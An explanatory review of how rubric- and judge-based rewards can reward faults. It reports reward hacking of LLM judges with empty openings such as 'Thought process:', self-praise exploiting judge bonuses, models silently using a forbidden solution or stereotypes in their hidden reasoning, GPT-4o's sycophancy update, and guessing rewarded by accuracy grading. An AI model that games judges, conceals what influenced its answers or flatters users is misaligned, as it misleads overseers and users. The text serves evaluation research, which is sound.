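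Reward hacking can also make answers shorter. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared a model's answers with a correct reference answer. The model ended up writing only empty openings such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step", and the judge kept accepting them. On one set of questions, this judge accepted the opening "Thought process:" as a correct answer 67% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 29% of the time.

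To fix this, the researchers kept only the first sentence of each of 20,000 generated solutions, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to a judge's training data. The new judges accepted almost none of the empty openings, and the smaller one agreed closely with people on ordinary answers (kappa 0.90). Anyone who read a few of the model's answers would have noticed this failure, but excessive but sensible critiques are easier to miss.

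Some tricks lie between these extremes. *OPD Before RL* describes answers that earned credit by asserting their own correctness. When the researchers graded them again with instructions to ignore such claims and to quote the passage that met each content criterion, the scores fell. For the truck pair, a judge with these instructions would have to quote the words that explain why leaning means touching, and could not give credit for a claim like "This explanation covers every step".

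### Biases in the independent judge

Much of this evidence relies on independent judges, which are also only proxies for quality. Yang and colleagues reply that a fixed bias cannot explain their result. Suppose the independent judge always scores answers 5 points too low:

independent score = quality − 5

The whole curve is then 5 points too low, but it still rises and falls with quality. A fixed bias in the training judge shifts its scores in the same way. So if one score rises while the other falls, at least one judge's error must have changed during training.

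This reply is correct, but it doesn't show which judge's error changed. Suppose the independent judge dislikes long answers more than readers do:

independent score = quality − k × length

If answers get longer during training, this score can fall while quality stays the same. In the medical comparison without a rubric, answers grew by about 3,700 characters and the overall rating fell by 1.02 points. A judge that deducted only 0.28 points too many per 1,000 extra characters would produce the entire fall. Such a bias is realistic, since Maia Polo and colleagues found that six model judges all favoured long answers less than people did.

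Length is a weaker explanation when judges check single criteria, as they did in the dropout study and in the measurement of the exploitation rate. A judge that dislikes long answers can still find a required fact in one, although it may overlook some. Yang and colleagues also report that late in ordinary training, many answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. This is evidence of a real decline that does not depend on the judge's scores. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results would not hold under a bias that changed along with the answers.

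A bias towards a certain style can instead hide a decline. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added known biases to a judge. The reward was the judge's ordinary score plus a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a certain feature, such as self-praise or particular words. In six of eight settings, the model learned to exploit the bonus, and the total reward climbed while the ordinary score stalled or fell.

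The researchers then tested the models on other benchmarks. For models trained to follow instructions, these were the scores:

| Training | Instruction-following test | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Without a bonus | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| Bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 9.5 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 |

In the Arena-Hard benchmark, a model judge compares pairs of answers. The model that had learned to praise itself did much worse at following instructions, yet scored higher on Arena-Hard than the model trained without a bonus. The researchers suspect that the Arena-Hard judge also gives higher scores to this style. A developer who used only this benchmark as the independent test would have missed the decline in instruction following.

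Developers should investigate when two judges' scores diverge, but scores that rise together do not prove that quality has improved. To find out which judge is wrong, people could rate a random sample of answers from when the independent judge's score peaked and from the end of training, without knowing which answers came from which point. Comparing answers of similar length would show how much of the difference depends on length. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* also recommends reviewing a random sample of cases where the evaluators agree, because both may have made the same mistake.

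### What a report should disclose

Readers can allow for a shared judge only if they know about it. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini both as a training judge and to grade the final HealthBench answers, and disclosed this. The researchers then had GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from a different family, grade the same saved answers. These are the scores of systems that each trained with one judge:

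| Training judge | Graded by GPT-4o-mini | Graded by GLM-5.3-Flash | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.54 | 28.47 | 5.07 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.89 | 30.80 | 3.09 |
| Qwen3-235B | 30.95 | 29.00 | 1.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 29.64 | 28.45 | 1.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.81 | 33.15 | 0.66 |

GPT-4o-mini scored the systems trained with GPT-4o and DeepSeek almost equally, but GLM-5.3-Flash scored them nearly 5 points apart. The biggest drop was for the system trained with GPT-4o, which belongs to the same family as GPT-4o-mini. Evaluating with a different model from the training judge's company may therefore not be enough. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* similarly found that a judge from the training judge's family detected the decline but understated it. The panel of Mahmoud and colleagues included GPT-5.4, which comes from the same company as both training judges. If it shared their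 errors, the true exploitation rates were higher than reported.

Two judges' scores are easier to compare when both grade the same answers. *Autorubric* (2026) also used one model for training and evaluation, and found a smaller gain with an independent judge. But the independent judge graded newly generated answers, so the difference could have come from the judge or the answers.

A report on a system trained with a rubric or a judge should disclose at least the following:

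| Shared by reward and test | What to disclose | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | The model, version and instructions used in each role | Grade the same saved answers with a judge from another family |
| The rubric | Who wrote it, and how much weight it gives to the presence of content and to the absence of faults | Test on criteria kept out of training, and also without a rubric |
| The model family | The families of the system, the training judge and the evaluator | Recalculate the results without judges from the shared family |

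*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) tested whether the choice of judge affected its results on how often medical systems gave confident answers when they should not have. The ranking of the systems depended on whether GPT-5.5 judged alone or judges from other providers graded each system. When all four judges were used together, removing any one of them did not change the ranking.

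A report should also include the average length of answers before and after training, the number of training runs, and how the final version was chosen. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a reporting format that includes which data were used for tuning and which for the final test, and whether graders knew which system they were grading.

*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* points out that selecting prompts by a judge's score can have the same effect as training, so these rules also apply when developers select prompts without training the model. If a team tries 40 prompts for explaining loan decisions, it should report that number, name the judge that chose the winner, and use a different evaluator on new applications for the final score.

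## Evaluations that reward the behaviour they should detect

A separate evaluator for the final score doesn't help if it rewards the fault it is meant to detect. A test has this problem when a system can raise its expected score by showing the unwanted behaviour or by hiding it better. For example, if an honesty test deducts points whenever an explanation mentions a shortcut, a system that takes shortcuts without disclosing them scores higher than one that takes the same shortcuts and discloses them.

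Ordinary noise averages out over a long test, but this fault does not. Suppose an honest system deserves 70 points and a system that hides its shortcuts deserves 60, and the test adds 20 points for hiding shortcuts. The expected scores are:

honest system = 70

system that hides its shortcuts = 60 + 20 = 80

When an evaluation ranks systems in the wrong order because it rewards the behaviour it should detect, a longer test makes that wrong order more certain. The error depends on the behaviour, whereas a fixed bias shifts every score equally and leaves the order correct. The error exists before anyone optimises for the score, and training on the score then makes the behaviour more common.

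### The forbidden solution

In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) deliberately set up such a case. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, multiple-choice algebra questions. Each prompt contained a "math book" with three problems, including the question itself, and worked solutions to that question and one other. They instructed the model not to use the solutions. The model then wrote out its reasoning, which serves as the explanation, and chose an answer.

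A reward model scored each response from the text alone, so it had no information about whether the model had really used the solution. The researchers checked its preferences on 200 questions, each with three prepared responses: a wrong one, a correct one that didn't mention the solution, and a correct one that admitted using it. On average, the reward model scored both correct responses above the wrong one, but scored the admission below the silent response. Without the instruction in the prompt, correct responses scored highly either way. Penalising an admission of breaking the rule is reasonable, but silent use breaks the same rule and was not penalised.

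The researchers then had the model write 16 responses to each of 254 test questions and kept the highest-reward response to each question. Accuracy rose from 75.2% for a single response to 93.6%, while the share of responses that admitted using the solution fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. That fall may be chance, because one percentage point is two or three of the 254 responses and the figures varied by nearly as much between runs. It is safer to conclude that admissions were already rare and that selection did not make them more common.

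### Taking the solution away

High accuracy doesn't prove that the model used the solution, because a reward model can also recognise good algebra without it. The researchers replaced the solution with one to an unrelated problem and ran the same questions again. If accuracy falls, the original solution must have contributed.

They did the same in a second setting, on gender stereotypes. The model chose a male or female pronoun to fill a gap in a sentence about, say, a toolmaker and a client, and the prompt told it not to rely on stereotypes about professions. In the comparison prompts, "person" replaced the profession. The table shows how often the model gave the correct answer in algebra and how often it chose the stereotypical pronoun.

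| Setting | Responses to choose from | With the cue | Cue removed | Difference | Admitted, with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 1 | 75.2% | 56.4% | 18.8 | 2.7% |
| Algebra | 16 | 93.6% | 78.6% | 15.0 | 1.7% |
| Pronouns | 1 | 56.7% | 49.1% | 7.6 | 23.3% |
| Pronouns | 16 | 72.4% | 51.5% | 20.9 | 30.3% |

In algebra, selection raised accuracy by 22 points even without the solution, so the rise to 93.6% is not evidence that the model relied on the solution more. But the solution accounted for 15 points of the final accuracy, and only 1.7% of responses mentioned using it. At least 13% of the selected responses were therefore probably correct because of a solution they did not mention.

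Ferreira and colleagues also counted individual responses that were correct and did not admit using the solution, but whose counterparts were wrong when the prompt lacked the solution. This count rose with the number of responses to choose from. However, they compared the best of 16 responses with a random response to the prompt without the solution, so selection would have raised the count even if the model had never used the solution.

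In the pronoun setting, selection clearly increased reliance on the cue, since the difference grew from 7.6 to 20.9 points. Admissions also became more common, so the reward mainly favoured the stereotype rather than its concealment. The admission figures are rough, because the language model that identified admissions agreed with the researchers' labels on only 79% of 100 pronoun responses, compared with 95% in algebra. It even found admissions in 8 to 10% of responses to prompts that named no profession.

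### Training and a repair

Training gives better evidence than selection because the same trained model answers both versions of the prompt. The researchers trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring of ten responses to each training question over the lowest-scoring. In seven of eight comparisons, the cue affected the answers more after training than before, but admissions did not increase as much.

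To fix this, they gave the reward model information missing from the response. Before scoring, a program checked whether removing the cue changed the answer. If it did, the program added a sentence to the response, such as "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK." A stricter version added the sentence only if the answer was correct (or stereotypical) with the cue but not without it.

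The table shows the share of responses that matched the cue only when it was present and did not mention using it. The figures come from the larger of the two reward models tested.

| Training | Algebra | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% | 13.7% |
| Ordinary reward | 27.2% | 20.8% |
| Sentence added whenever the answer changed | 28.3% | 10.7% |
| Sentence added under the stricter rule | 23.6% | 12.3% |

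Ordinary training made the problem worse in both settings, though only slightly in algebra. But with the smaller reward model, the share for pronouns fell from 13.7% to 13.2%, so the harm depends on the reward model's preferences. The repair worked well for pronouns. In algebra, only the stricter rule helped, and it returned the share to about its level before training.

When the best of 16 responses was chosen, the stricter rule removed 41% of the advantage from having the solution and 71% of the advantage from having the profession. The simpler rule removed 9% and 32%. Adding the sentence to every response had little effect, so the benefit came from the information about which answers had changed.

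However, the repair did not make explanations more candid in this test. Admissions in algebra stayed at about 2% because the program added the sentence whether or not a response had already admitted using the solution. Responses that used the solution therefore lost points either way, and selection shifted towards answers that did not depend on it.

The repair can also penalise a correct response that never used the solution. The model samples its answers, so two runs can differ by chance, and such a response may get the sentence anyway. The stricter rule also requires knowing which answer the cue favours. A more basic limit, which Ferreira and colleagues note, is that both settings had a cue that was easy to find and remove. In a preliminary test on software questions, the models trained with the repair relied less on the solutions in only five of eight comparisons.

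### Thumbs up for agreement

User approval can create the same kind of incentive. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that the company released in April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions.

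The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on a small number of users and looked at the same kind of ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage. These results and most of its automated evaluations were good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update because users seemed to like the model. It later called this the wrong decision.

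The release tests were supposed to show whether the update was an improvement, and OpenAI's guidelines discourage sycophancy. But a user told that their plan is excellent may give a thumbs-up whether or not the plan is any good. An explanation of why the user is right can also get a better rating than a correct explanation of why they are wrong. Since the ratings also served as a reward, the tests could favour the same behaviour as the training, much as a shared judge can in rubric training.

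The account does not establish how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI published no figures and described its explanation as an early assessment. The update combined several changes, and OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. The expert testers had not identified sycophancy either. Some were more concerned about the model's tone and style.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block releases over behavioural problems even when user tests look good. It also planned an optional early trial for users, which could repeat the mistake if it mainly asked whether people liked the model. A more direct test would ask the model the same question twice, with the user stating opposite opinions. If the model agrees with both opinions and explains why each is right, it is following the user. Ordinary ratings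 don't detect this because each user sees only one of the two answers.

### Points for lucky guesses

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that grading answers as simply right or wrong also rewards guessing, which developers want to reduce. If a model has a probability p of being right, a guess earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so guessing scores higher on average whenever p is above zero. Of ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave at most partial credit.

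OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article about this research, gives results for two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Accuracy fairly measures how many questions a model can get right when it always tries to answer, but it is misleading for choosing a model that should admit what it doesn't know.

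The proposed remedy is to deduct points for errors and to state the deduction in the question. If a model should answer only when its probability of being right is above t, the deduction for a wrong answer is:

penalty = t / (1 − t)

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. A model that is 80% confident averages 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering, so it should answer. At 60%, it averages 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points and scores better by answering "I don't know".

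*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested how grading affects the case for using a method that reduces errors. Four models attempted each of 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice and gave a final answer only if the two attempts were consistent. The error rates below are derived from the published scores.

| Model | Right: before | Right: after | Wrong: before | Wrong: after |
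|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The method cut errors in all four models, by about two thirds in three of them, but it also lowered every model's accuracy. A developer who reports only accuracy therefore has a reason to reject it. When the prompt stated a penalty of one point per error, the method improved every model's score. It also helped slightly when the prompt stated that there was no penalty, but then the models chose the better of their two attempts instead of declining to answer.

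Penalties also have problems. In the SimpleQA comparison of the two smaller models, a system that never answered would score 0 and beat both. The right penalty also depends on the use, since a wrong elevator capacity is more dangerous than a wrong acronym. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state how sure they want a model to be, so a test that always states the penalty is somewhat artificial. Reporting the shares of right, wrong and missing answers lets readers apply their own penalty.

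Scoring explanations can encourage the same kind of guessing. If a rubric gives a point for each reason and nothing for "the premise doesn't settle this", a system scores higher by inventing a reason, even for a pair as debatable as the one about the man and the truck.

### Counting admissions

A developer who has read about hidden shortcuts might reward a system for admitting that it used them. Suppose each of 100 questions includes a hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is neutral", and the hints change 40 of the system's answers. A program counts the explanations that contain the phrase "I used the hint", and the developer trains the system to raise that count.

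The easiest way to raise the count is to add the phrase to every explanation. The system then scores 100 out of 100, but 60 of its admissions are false, and a reader can no longer tell which answers depended on the hint. The program would also miss a true admission that was worded differently, such as "The professor's opinion decided it for me." A model judge would catch the paraphrase, but as with faithfulness in general, the text alone would not show whether the statement was true.

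To find out, the developer can run every question again without the hint. If the answer changes, the hint probably influenced it. Hase and Potts, whose training method rewards explanations that help predict a model's answers, use a score that combines two shares:

score = √(share of influenced answers with an admission × share of uninfluenced answers without one)

Here are three invented systems that respond to the hints in the same way but write different explanations:

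| System | Admissions when the hint changed the answer | Admissions when it didn't | Total admissions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never admits | 0 of 40 | 0 of 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Always admits | 40 of 40 | 60 of 60 | 100 | 0 |
| Admits selectively | 32 of 40 | 6 of 60 | 38 | 0.85 |

The system that always admits to using the hint ranks first by phrase count, but by combined score it ties with the system that never does. A system can't get a good combined score through wording alone, because the wording of its first explanation doesn't affect its answer in the second run. It has to mention the hint when it matters and omit it otherwise.

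Plain accuracy would be a poor substitute for this score. In Hase and Potts's experiments, one group of hints changed gpt-oss-120b's answers only 16% of the time, so an observer who always assumed that the hint had made no difference would have been right 84% of the time without reading any explanations.

Training on both kinds of mistake seems to work better than training on missed admissions alone. In one comparison, Hase and Potts's method raised the combined score by 27 points, while an earlier method that taught the model only to add missing admissions raised it by 5. The two methods also differ in other ways, so training on false admissions may not explain the whole gap. The trained model may still follow the professor as often as before, because it is rewarded for reporting the professor's influence accurately, not for resisting it.

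A test can change the input and still fail to penalise false claims about what influenced the answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 language models 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint, and measured how often their reasoning acknowledged a hint that had changed the answer. The rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. These figures are informative about the models as they are, but a model that claimed to have used every hint would score 100%. The rate would have the same weakness as the phrase count if it were used as a training reward.

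### What such tests cost

Changing the input takes many more runs. Young needed 41,832, because each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, or about 29% of the runs with a hint, and only these cases counted towards the result. Testing a hint that rarely changes the answer therefore takes very many questions.

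The measured rate of admissions depends on what counts as one. Young reports that three methods of detecting admissions gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases. For hints that stated someone's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more than chance would predict (κ = 0.06). The rate also depends on which part of the output is checked. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' working but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, but final answers may also mention fewer hints because they leave out most of the working.

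The biggest limitation is that researchers can remove only the cues they know about, and a good result for one cue may not apply to another. Across Young's 12 models, reasoning acknowledged 53.9% of the influential hints that appealed to someone's opinion, but only 35.5% of those that appealed to consistency. Hase and Potts found that their training carried over to new hints in favour of an answer but not to hints against one. A model could therefore learn to report the influence of a professor's support for an answer but not the influence of a professor's criticism of one.

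Some cues are also hard to remove completely. Replacing "toolmaker" with "person" changes one word, but an applicant's social background may show in the address, the school and the style of a letter. If researchers delete only the address, the answer may not change because the other details carry the same information. They would then wrongly conclude that background had no influence and accept a false explanation.
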